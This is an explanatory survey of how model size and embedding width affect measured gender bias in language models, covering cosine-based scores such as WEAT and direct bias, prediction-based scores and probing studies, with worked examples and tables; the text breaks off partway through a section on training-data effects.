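# How model size and embedding dimension affect measured gender bias in language model representations

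## Embeddings, model size and the ways gender association is measured

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors, called embeddings. Words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, which makes embeddings useful for tasks such as web search and classification. It also means that embeddings can reflect social associations. If people write about nurses and women in similar terms, the vector for "nurse" tends to be closer to "she" than to "he". Since 2016, researchers have developed several scores to measure this kind of association and applied them to models of very different sizes.

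Two models of different size can get different gender scores for several reasons. The larger one may have absorbed more of the stereotypes in its training text. The two may have learned from different text, with size having little to do with the difference. Or both may hold much the same associations but score differently because the larger model's vectors have more dimensions or spread differently through the space. Telling these explanations apart depends on what each score computes and on what "larger" means, which isn't obvious.

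### Static and contextual embeddings

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector. Most early research on bias used word2vec and GloVe, two methods that learn these vectors from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly used word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each for 3 million words and phrases from Google News.

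A word's contextual embedding depends on the sentence it appears in. The usual example in this literature is BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT starts with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, then revises it in a series of layers, each of which takes the other words in the sentence into account. As a result, "engineer" in "she is an engineer" leaves the last layer with a different vector from "engineer" in "the engineer was late". "Engineer" therefore has no single vector to measure, so a researcher has to pick a sentence and a layer, and the choice can change the score.

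The number of numbers in each vector is the embedding dimension, or width, written $d$. To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, nearly everyone uses cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Unrelated words should in principle score near 0, but in many contextual models they do not, because the vectors cluster in similar directions (anisotropy). The formula works for vectors with any number of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in 300 dimensions as in 1,024.

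### How width and parameter count are tied

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For transformers, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give an approximation for a model with $L$ layers:

$$N \approx 12 \times L \times d^2$$

The 12 comes from the sizes of the matrices in each layer. Attention, the step in which the words of a sentence exchange information, uses four matrices of $d$ by $d$, and the feed-forward step that follows uses two matrices of $d$ by $4d$. Together they contain $4d^2+8d^2=12d^2$ parameters. The vocabulary table adds one row of $d$ numbers for every entry.

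For BERT-base, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 84.9 million parameters. The vocabulary has about 30,500 entries of 768 numbers each, which add another 23.4 million. The total is about 108 million, while *BERT* (2018) reports 110 million. Smaller parts, such as the table that encodes word positions, make up most of the gap.

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, trained small versions of BERT in 24 sizes, varying the number of layers and the width. People still use these models. For example, the classifiers in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) start from the six below. The last column gives the formula's estimate, which excludes the vocabulary table.

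| Model | Layers | Width $d$ | All parameters (millions) | $12Ld^2$ (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 | 12.6 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 | 25.2 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 | 84.9 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 | 302 |

The two right-hand columns differ greatly for the smallest models because almost all of BERT-tiny's parameters are in its vocabulary table. BERT-base is 25 times larger than BERT-tiny by total parameters, but 216 times larger if the table is excluded. Researchers do not agree on which count to use. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, Kaplan and colleagues excluded the vocabulary and position tables, while the Chinchilla study, an influential later work on the same question, used total parameters. A plot of bias against "model size"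 can therefore change shape depending on which count is used. "Model size" is even harder to apply to static embeddings, which consist only of the vocabulary table. A word2vec table with 3 million entries of 300 numbers each has 900 million parameters, well above BERT-large, yet nobody would call word2vec the bigger language model.

Because width enters the formula squared, developers who want a larger model usually increase both its width and its depth. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) follows a typical schedule, with a width of 512 for models of up to 50 million parameters outside the vocabulary, 1,024 for 200 to 500 million, and 4,096 for 5 to 10 billion. Models on such a schedule differ in both size and width, so comparing them cannot show which of the two changed a bias score.

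Embedding width and parameter count do not always change together. BERT-small and BERT-medium both have a width of 512, but they have 29.1 and 41.7 million parameters. BERT-medium's four extra layers account for the whole difference, since 4 × 12 × 512² is 12.6 million. If a gender score changes between these two models, the number of dimensions cannot be the reason. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT-mini, small, medium and base themselves, so their experiment includes this pair. The grid of models from Turc and colleagues also allows the reverse comparison, in which width changes but size barely does. A model with 12 layers at width 512 has 54.3 million parameters, and one with 4 layers at width 768 has 53.4 million.

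Neither comparison is fully controlled, because depth changes in both. Turc and colleagues found that their small pretrained models gained much more from depth than from width, so two models of equal size may differ in capability. Kaplan and colleagues used larger models and found that shape had little effect. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (the prediction error) of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so this result does not show whether a bias score would agree between vectors of 4,288 numbers and vectors of 1,600.

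### Scores computed from vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the difference between two word vectors. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and what remains, roughly, is whatever distinguishes the two words. This is the gender direction:

$$g=\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}$$

A single word pair is an unreliable basis for measuring gender because its words can differ in other ways. "Man" can also be a verb or an exclamation, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" cannot. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. In the Google News vectors, this direction explained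 the majority of the variance, far more than any other.

This analysis works less well for contextual models. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) repeated it on BERT-base with 25 word pairs and found that the pairs' difference vectors barely correlated with one another. The principal component mostly followed two outlying pairs, and it represented the other 23 better when those two were removed. A "gender direction" for BERT may therefore depend heavily on which word pairs researchers choose.

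Given a direction, the gender polarity of a word $w$ is its signed cosine with it:

$$\text{polarity}(w)=\cos(\vec{w},g)$$

When the axis is "he" minus "she", positive values lean towards "he" and negative values towards "she". The sign is a convention, and Bolukbasi and colleagues use "she" minus "he" instead. To test whether the lean was related to human stereotypes, they asked crowd workers to rate occupations. The ratings correlated with the occupations' positions on the she–he axis at 0.51. The correlation between word2vec and GloVe was higher, at 0.81.

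Direct bias averages the lean over $n$ words, $w_1$ to $w_n$, that ought to be neutral, ignoring its side:

$$\text{direct bias}=\frac{|\text{polarity}(w_1)|^c+\dots+|\text{polarity}(w_n)|^c}{n}$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strictly the score measures bias. At $c=1$ the score is the average absolute polarity, and at $c=0$ any overlap counts as full bias. For 327 occupations in the 300-dimensional Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained 0.08 at $c=1$, which they took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since an average of absolute values is above zero even for vectors that point in random directions.

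The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, does without a gender direction. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts; *Science* published a revised version of their paper in 2017. Its target words form two sets, $X$ and $Y$ (male and female names, for example), and its attribute words form another two, $A$ and $B$ (such as career and family words). For each target word it takes the average cosine with $A$ minus the average cosine with $B$:

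$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size ranges from −2 to 2. A permutation test calculates a p-value by randomly reassigning the target words between $X$ and $Y$ and counting how often the result is at least as strong as with the real division. Using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. For male and female terms, the effect size was 1.06 with mathematics and arts words and 1.24 with science and arts words.

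WEAT handles two groups at a time. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, wanted a score that would also work for race and religion, where there are more. Theirs takes a set $T$ of words that stand for the groups and several sets of attributes $A_1,\dots,A_k$, and averages over every combination:

$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,k}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\text{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(\vec{t},\vec{a})\bigr)$$

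Despite its name, mean average cosine similarity (MAC) averages cosine distance, so a higher MAC means less similarity. Manzini and colleagues took values near 1 to mean little bias. They reported a gender MAC of 0.623 for word2vec vectors trained on Reddit posts, which rose to 0.700 after they removed the gender component from neutral words.

### A worked example

In a toy space with $d=3$, "he" is (3, 4, 0) and "she" is (−3, 4, 0). The gender direction is their difference, (6, 0, 0), so only the first coordinate represents gender. "Engineer" is (1, 2, 2), with length 3, and "nurse" is (−2, 3, 6), with length 7.

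The polarity of "engineer" is (1 × 6) / (3 × 6) = 0.333, a lean towards "he". The polarity of "nurse" is (−2 × 6) / (7 × 6) = −0.286, a lean towards "she". "Nurse" has the larger first coordinate in absolute terms but the smaller lean, because cosine divides the coordinate by the length of the whole vector.

In this example of a WEAT, $A$ contains only "he" and $B$ only "she". The cosine of "engineer" with "he" is 11/15 and with "she" 5/15, so its association is 0.400. For "nurse", the cosines are 6/35 and 18/35, so its association is −0.343. With one word in each target set, the effect size is exactly 2. Any two different associations would give 2 or −2, because two values always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean. A usable test needs more words, so we add "pilot" at (4, 4, 7) and "librarian" at (−1, 4, 8).

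| Word | Polarity | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | WEAT association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| pilot | 0.444 | 0.622 | 0.089 | 0.533 |
| nurse | −0.286 | 0.171 | 0.514 | −0.343 |
| librarian | −0.111 | 0.289 | 0.422 | −0.133 |

The first pair averages 0.467 and the second −0.238. Dividing the difference, 0.705, by the standard deviation of all four associations, 0.363, gives an effect size of 1.94. Direct bias, the mean absolute value of the four polarities, is 0.294.

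If all four associations were ten times weaker in a second model, direct bias would fall to 0.029, but the WEAT effect size would stay at 1.94 because its numerator and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Direct bias measures how strong the gender associations are, while the effect size measures how cleanly they separate the occupations into two groups.

MAC can stay the same when an occupation's gender lean reverses. With "he" and "she" as $T$ and the four occupations as a single attribute set, MAC is 0.603. Changing the first coordinate of "nurse" from −2 to 2 reverses its lean, but MAC is still 0.603, because "nurse" gains as much similarity to "he" as it loses to "she". In this example MAC measures only how close occupations lie to the part that "he" and "she" have in common, and contains no information about gender lean. With real word lists the changes will not cancel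 so exactly, but the weakness is general. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that MAC does not distinguish a stereotype of one group from a stereotype of another. They add that Manzini and colleagues used no neutral control words, so it is unclear how far below 1 an unbiased list would fall. Words about people may simply lie closer to other words about people. A rise in MAC after some treatment of the vectors is therefore weak evidence that gender differences have shrunk.

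### Scores computed from predictions

BERT learned its vectors by filling in blanks, and one can ask it to fill in a blank directly. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, built a score on this. They give the model a template such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank. Next they hide the occupation too, which leaves "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" again. The second figure, the prior, captures how much the model favours "he" in such a sentence when it knows nothing about the job. The same two steps for "she" complete the log-probability bias score:

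$$\log\frac{p_{he}}{\text{prior}_{he}}-\log\frac{p_{she}}{\text{prior}_{she}}$$

In an invented example, "engineer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers that of "she" from 0.20 to 0.10. The score is log 1.5 minus log 0.5, which is 1.10. If the occupation had changed neither probability, the score would be 0, even though the model already preferred "he". The correction removes any general preference for male pronouns and keeps only what the occupation adds. Ali and colleagues use the same formula over 28 occupations and several templates, but they put "she" first, so a positive score in their work means a lean towards "she".

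Kurita and colleagues ran both WEAT and their own prediction-based score on BERT. For career and family words, WEAT gave an effect size of 0.50 and their score gave 1.13. They tested five associations, three of them about gender. WEAT did not reach significance at the 1% level on any of them, while the prediction-based score did on all five. The comparison is inexact because they fixed the targets for their own score to common words such as "he" and "she". Many of the original WEAT words made the templates ungrammatical, and BERT's vocabulary lacked some of the others. They also acknowledge that the problem may be how they extracted vectors from BERT rather than WEAT itself. Even so, the same model showed significant bias by one measure and not by the other.

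The log-probability score needs a model that makes predictions in context, so it cannot be applied to static embeddings, as *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) notes. To compare word2vec and BERT on the same measure, a study has to use one based on vectors.

In research on generated text, "gender polarity" can also describe a passage that a model has written. *BOLD* (2021), a collection of prompts for testing bias in text generators, uses it this way. One version of the measure counts words such as "he" and "she". Another looks up each word of the passage in a fixed set of word2vec vectors and computes its cosine with "she" minus "he". It then combines the results, giving extra weight to the most gendered words, and labels the passage female at 0.25 or above and male at −0.25 or below. Every model is scored with the same vectors, so a difference in BOLD polarity between a small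 and a large model reflects what they write and cannot come from the width of their own embeddings.

| Measure | What it reads | Range | Value taken as no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender polarity | Vectors | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Direct bias | Vectors | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| WEAT effect size | Vectors | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| MAC | Vectors | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Log-probability bias score | Predictions for a blank | No fixed limits | 0 |
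| BOLD gender polarity | Generated text | −1 to 1 | 0 |

### Comparing scores between models

A fixed range does not make a score comparable between models. Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a vector score. Its extreme values should not depend on how a particular model places the gender words, and it should indicate no bias only when every word is unbiased. None of the scores they analysed meets both.

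The WEAT effect size has fixed extremes, but it can be 0 even when individual occupations lean strongly towards one gender, as long as the two target sets contain the same mixture of leans. A larger value also doesn't always mean a clearer bias. Schröder and colleagues compared two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the selection in which stereotypically male and female jobs were further apart got the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but should not be used to measure its size. Direct bias also has fixed extremes, but a badly chosen principal component can make it miss a biased word or flag a neutral one.

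The association of a single word, $s(w,A,B)$, has the opposite problem. It is 0 exactly when the word is equally similar to both genders, but its maximum depends on the model. After each word is scaled to length 1, the maximum equals the distance between the average "he"-type vector and the average "she"-type vector. In the toy space this distance is 1.2, which is why every association in the table is 1.2 times the polarity next to it. Schröder and colleagues report distances of 0.568 for BERT-base and 1.123 for BERT-large, so an occupation with the same polarity in both would get about twice the association in the larger model. The exact figures deserve some caution because the same results list 5.206 for XLNet, and two averages of length-1 vectors can never be more than 2 apart. This suggests that the vectors had not all been scaled. Even so, a larger model can show a larger association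 simply because it places "he" and "she" further apart.

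## The view that larger models absorb more gender stereotypes

If a larger model gets a higher gender score, the obvious explanation is that it has learned more of the stereotypes in its training text. Language models learn by predicting words. If writers mostly follow "the nurse said that" with "she", a model makes fewer mistakes by giving "she" a higher probability than "he". A model with more parameters can fit such patterns more closely, and Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error falls steadily as models grow.

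In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) cite two papers from the same year on how larger models memorise more of their training data, and argue that this raises the risk of picking up its biases. They also suggest that extra capacity may let a model capture subtler biases. Crude stereotypes need very little capacity, and even word2vec picked up associations that correlated with human ratings of occupations. A larger model could also learn stereotypes about occupations that seldom appear in the text, and stereotypes that depend on a combination of words.

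However, bias should rise with size only until the model matches its training text. If 80% of the nurses in that text are "she", the best prediction is 80%, and a model that goes higher is predicting worse. A larger model should also make better use of other clues in the sentence, such as one that this particular nurse is a man, so it should rely less on the stereotype.

### Early comparisons of model sizes

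*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) includes one of the first comparisons of different-sized models from the same family. Crowd workers in the United States wrote its 16,995 tests, which cover gender, profession, race and religion. A typical gender test is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype, "determined" as its opposite and "fish" as a nonsense option. The stereotype score is the percentage of tests in which a model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so 50 means no preference.

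The models in each family learned from the same text. The overall score rose from 56.4 to 58.2 to 60.1 across three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It also rose from 58.3 to 59.3 between BERT-base and BERT-large, and from 50.5 to 54.8 between the two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT. It stayed at about 54 in XLNet. Nadeem and colleagues concluded that stereotyping increases with model size, and thought this might be unavoidable as long as models learn from real text.

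The gender results are less uniform. On the fill-in-the-blank gender tests, GPT-2's score rose with model size from 62.7 to 67.6, but both sizes of BERT scored 61.2 and both sizes of RoBERTa scored about 53.5. The tests cover only 40 gender terms, such as "mother" and "schoolboy", and Nadeem and colleagues set aside a quarter of them for development. On that quarter, BERT-large scored 2.6 points above BERT-base, so changing the terms can create or remove a gap of this size.

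A second problem is that a model has to be able to do a test before the test can measure its bias. A model that cannot distinguish sensible sentences from nonsense will choose more or less at random and score near 50. In a harder task, where the model chooses a follow-up sentence, RoBERTa-base chose a sensible sentence over an irrelevant one in only 57% of the gender tests, compared with 82% for RoBERTa-large. The stereotype score was 46 for RoBERTa-base and 52 for RoBERTa-large. Some of that increase probably reflects the smaller model's failure at the task.

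Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, compared five versions of GPT-2 by changing a word and watching the prediction move. In their example, "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

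$$\text{total effect}=\frac{p(he\mid man)\,/\,p(she\mid man)}{p(he\mid nurse)\,/\,p(she\mid nurse)}-1$$

Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or 92.6. Vig and colleagues averaged this over the 2,873 sentences in their Professions dataset, which they made from 169 occupations. They also used two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender, with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she ___". In this example, they took the ratio of the probabilities of "was caring", which suits the nurse, and "was screaming", which suits the farmer, and measured how much it changed when "he" replaced "she".

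| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | StereoSet gender score | Winobias effect | Winogender effect | Professions effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | – | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 | 62.7 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 | 66.2 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| Large | 774 | 67.6 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 | – | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random parameters had effects of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.12 on the three datasets. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect on Professions, but the untrained copy had half of the trained model's effect on Winogender and over a quarter of it on Winobias. Vig and colleagues attribute the rise on Winobias and Winogender to larger models' greater capacity to imitate their training text accurately, including its biases. On Winogender, however, most of the rise comes between the small and medium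 models, the effect peaks at the large one, and the dataset contributed only 44 sentences. The effect on Professions shows no trend until it jumps at XL.

The Professions effect is a doubtful measure of stereotypes because it depends on "man" as much as on "nurse". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still score 12.1 if its ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" were 13.1. A larger model could therefore score higher just by learning more firmly that "he" follows "man". The other two datasets avoid this problem but share a weakness with StereoSet, because the swap should hardly change the predictions of a model too weak to connect "she" with either the nurse or the farmer.

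Vig and colleagues also looked for where in the network the effect arises. Without changing the sentence, they set some of the internal values to what they would have been for "man" and measured how much the prediction changed. For occupations, the strongest effects came from the input word vectors and the first layer above them. So in GPT-2, much of the link between an occupation and a pronoun is already in the occupation's word vector before the later layers process the sentence.

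### More bias in prompts, fewer errors in a task

Tal and colleagues measured bias in two sizes of RoBERTa and three sizes each of DeBERTa and T5, all of which learn by filling in gaps, as BERT does. Their two measures of bias gave trends in opposite directions.

The first test used the prompt "[MASK] worked as a/an [OCCUPATION]", with the model filling in the mask. Tal and colleagues computed the log-probability bias score and used US employment statistics to set its sign, so that a positive score means a bias towards the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation. A software problem prevented them from testing DeBERTa, but the average score rose with model size in both RoBERTa and T5. The share of occupations with a positive score rose with size in T5 and was the same in both sizes of RoBERTa. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. One comparison excluded T5-base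 because neither "he" nor "she" was among its top ten predictions for any occupation.

The second test was Winogender, this time as a task with right and wrong answers. Tal and colleagues first trained all the models further on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. One test sentence begins "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time", and the model has to identify "she" as the engineer. Each sentence has a second version that differs only in the pronoun and has the same correct answer. If a model gets only one of the two right, the pronoun's gender must have made the difference, and Tal and colleagues call this a gender error. The error is stereotypical if the model fails on the female engineer and anti-stereotypical if it fails on the male one.

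In every family the larger models were more accurate and made fewer gender errors. Tal and colleagues then calculated what share of each model's errors were gender errors:

| Model | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | All gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| DeBERTa-large | 29% | 3% | 32% |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | 11% | 6% | 17% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 1% | 22% |
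| T5-base | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| T5-large | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| T5-3B | 16% | 1% | 17% |

The share of gender errors doubled in DeBERTa but rose only from 16% to 17% in T5, with a peak in between. The share of stereotypical errors rose with each increase in model size in all three families. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way, even though they make fewer gender errors.

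The number of gender errors can fall while their share of all errors rises. Suppose DeBERTa-base made 100 errors, of which 20 were gender errors. DeBERTa-xlarge made fewer gender errors, but they were 41% of its total, so it made at most 48 errors. Errors unrelated to gender therefore fell from 80 to about 28 or fewer. Stereotypical errors could have risen or fallen, from 17 for DeBERTa-base to anything below 20 for DeBERTa-xlarge. So the share of gender errors doubled mainly because the larger model made fewer other mistakes. If the sentences that clash with a stereotype are the hardest ones, they will make up a growing share of errors as models improve, even if a good model's associations are no stronger than a small model's.

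The prompt scores are better evidence of stronger associations, and they are compatible with the Winogender result because the two tests give the model different information. In "[MASK] worked as a nurse", the occupation is the only clue, so the stereotype is the best available guess, and a model that has learned its training text better will give that guess a higher probability. A Winogender sentence contains a further clue, which a better model uses. Better prediction could therefore explain both trends, since a larger model could absorb more of the stereotype and still rely on it less often.

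### How far these comparisons support the argument

With only two or three sizes per family, bias scores could rise with size by chance. If size had no effect, scores would still rise at every step half the time in a family of two models and one time in six in a family of three. The chance that the average prompt score would rise at every step in both RoBERTa and T5 is then 1 in 12. For the share of stereotypical errors in all three families, it is 1 in 72, which is harder to dismiss. Both figures assume that the families' results are independent, which they may not be, because all were tested on the same questions.

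These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of parameter count from that of the model's shape. From GPT-2 small to XL, the number of layers grows from 12 to 48 and the width from 768 to 1,600. The distilled version and GPT-2 small are the closest to a controlled pair, with the same width but 6 and 12 layers respectively. The Winobias effect is twice as large in GPT-2 small, and width cannot be the cause. But the two models also differ in training, since the distilled one was trained to imitate a larger model, and on Professions the distilled model has the larger effect.

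All the scores so far are computed from predictions without using cosines, so the increases cannot be an artefact of comparing vectors in more dimensions. This supports the capacity argument, but it also means the increases do not establish that cosine-based scores, such as gender polarity and WEAT, would rise as well.

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) measures how strongly models associate sex characteristics with the conventionally matching gender words. Its score, a log-probability ratio, was 0.42 for T5-small (60.5 million parameters) and 3.22 for Mixtral-8x7B (46.7 billion). The largest model in each family also scored higher than the smallest. We would expect this pattern if models with more capacity absorb more gender associations, although an association between bodies and gender words is not the same as a stereotype about jobs.

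In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data. The encoders process the whole sentence, as BERT does, and the decoders predict each word from the ones before it, as GPT-2 does. When choosing pronouns for Winogender sentences, larger decoders chose male pronouns less often. The encoders' trend was noisier, and male pronouns remained over-represented in both types of model.

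This may not be evidence against the capacity argument. A small model that has learned little about occupations can default to the more common pronoun, usually "he". A larger model that has learned to link nurses with women will use "she" more often and be more stereotyped as a result. Unlike the log-probability score, a simple pronoun count does not correct for the general preference for "he", so the two measures can move in opposite directions. The models that Weller and colleagues trained would also suit a test on vectors, because the two largest sizes both have 28 layers but differ in width (1,024 and 1,792).

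Stańczak and colleagues (*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, 2021) found no clear effect of model size. They collected the names of 250,000 politicians, had language models supply adjectives and verbs for each name, and calculated how often the words most typical of each gender were positive or negative. They did this in seven languages and used statistics to separate the effects of language, architecture and size. In the multilingual models, the larger size shifted the frequency of positive or negative words by at most 1.3 percentage points, while the choice of language shifted it by up to 22. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that includes the *PLOS ONE* version of the study, repeats the conclusion that larger models were not significantly more biased.

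The result is a narrow exception to the pattern. The multilingual comparison has only two size categories, standard and large. Among English-only models the estimates varied more, and in the largest size category the typical words for male politicians were negative about 10 points more often. Sentiment about politicians also differs from occupational stereotyping. A model could strongly associate nurses with women and still describe male and female politicians equally positively.

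### Gender in the hidden states

Researchers can test the capacity argument more directly by examining a model's hidden states, the contextual vectors in each of its layers. To find out whether these vectors encode gender, they train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict gender from the vector alone.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed encoders for gender using 396,347 short biographies. Their method also accounts for how much data the probe needs to predict well, so information that is easier to extract counts for more. Gender was easy to extract from the first layer on in BERT-large, but not from the early layers of BERT-base. In every model they tested, it was easiest to extract from the final layer. Size seems to have affected which layers encode gender more than whether the model encodes it.

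Hai and Li (2026) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a decoder model, in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, using pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". They report the probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also report the separation, the distance between the centres of the two groups relative to the spread within them. In a second test, only 30% of the sentences contained a gendered word.

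| GPT-2 version | AUC, all sentences gendered | Separation | AUC, 30% gendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.000 | 10.4 | 0.699 |
| Medium | 1.000 | 14.2 | 0.702 |
| Large | 1.000 | 16.4 | 0.691 |
| XL | 1.000 | 18.7 | 0.715 |

Only the separation grew with model size, by 80% from GPT-2 small to XL. Gender did not become easier to decode, because the probe was already perfect on the smallest model. According to Hai and Li's theory, any separation above about 4 is enough for that. The mixed test stayed nearly flat because no probe can do better than chance on sentences that contain no gender, which limits the AUC to 0.755 for a model of any size. When Hai and Li had a language model reword the sentences more naturally, the separation fell by about half but was still larger in GPT-2 large (9.3) than in GPT-2 small (5.3).

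The sentences differ in an explicit gender word, and any competent model has to tell "he" from "she", so this growth is not evidence of more stereotyping. Separation for race, religion and age also roughly doubled between small and XL, so the larger models seem to separate all these groups more. Embedding dimension doubled over the same range, and separation is easy to overestimate when vectors have many dimensions. In a check with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no real difference between the groups, the usual estimate was 3.24, compared with 0.50 from Hai and Li's corrected method, which they used for all the figures above. The correction removes most of the error, but it cannot show whether the wider vectors or the additional parameters increased the separation.

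The trend also does not hold across model families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has several times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but its separation was only 8.3, below that of GPT-2 small. Unlike GPT-2, it is a chat model, and the training that turns a base model into a chat model can change gender associations by itself. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed a model through three stages of such training, in which the odds that it assumed a female character rose to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model. Two chat models of different sizes may therefore differ because of their later training. Results also depend on what the probe has to detect. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached only 0.717 at its best layer when the only sign of gender was the name at the end of a message.

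There is little evidence on the most important question here, which is whether occupations themselves become more polarised by gender as models grow. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measures how far mentioning an occupation moves the representation of a person's name along a gender direction, in models that include Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating this measurement at several sizes of one model family would answer the question. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) includes two sizes of Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but its probes predict whether the model's answer will be stereotyped, and its results differ between models and datasets.

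Hai and Li took a probe trained on "he" and "she" sentences and applied it to 160 sentences with no gendered words, about 16 occupations that are mostly male or mostly female in the United States. In all six models, the probe tended to classify the occupations according to stereotype, with AUCs from 0.688 to 0.873. Qwen, the largest model, had the highest AUC, but BERT-base, the smallest, came second with 0.818, ahead of all four sizes of GPT-2. The ranking is tentative because it rests on so few occupations, but it is hard to explain by capacity alone. BERT-base also differs from GPT-2 in that it is an encoder and was trained on Wikipedia and books, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

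## The view that training data decide what size does

BERT-base and GPT-2 were trained on different text, and that may matter more than their sizes. On this view, a larger model follows its training text more closely, so the same increase in size could raise the gender bias score with one set of training text and lower it with another. Tal and colleagues could not have detected this, because they had only one set of training text for each model family.

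A rise in measured bias with model size is easy to explain, since a larger model can learn associations that a smaller one misses. A fall is harder to explain, and should happen only where small models overstate the association in their training text. For example, "nurse" might go with "she" 80% of the time in one corpus and 60% in another. If a small model trained on either corpus learns only that people in caring jobs are "she" about 70% of the time, a larger model that learns about nurses in particular would move up to 80% on the first corpus and down to 60% on the second.

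### Four sizes of BERT on three corpora

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea. They trained BERT-mini, small, medium and base from scratch, with 11.3 to 110.1 million parameters and widths of 256 to 768. Each size was trained on English Wikipedia, on English web text from Common Crawl, and on a mixture of the two. For the mixture, they alternated between the two corpora at every step, which gave Wikipedia more weight than its length would have. Each of the twelve models trained for 8,000 steps, and all four sizes saw the same text for each training set.

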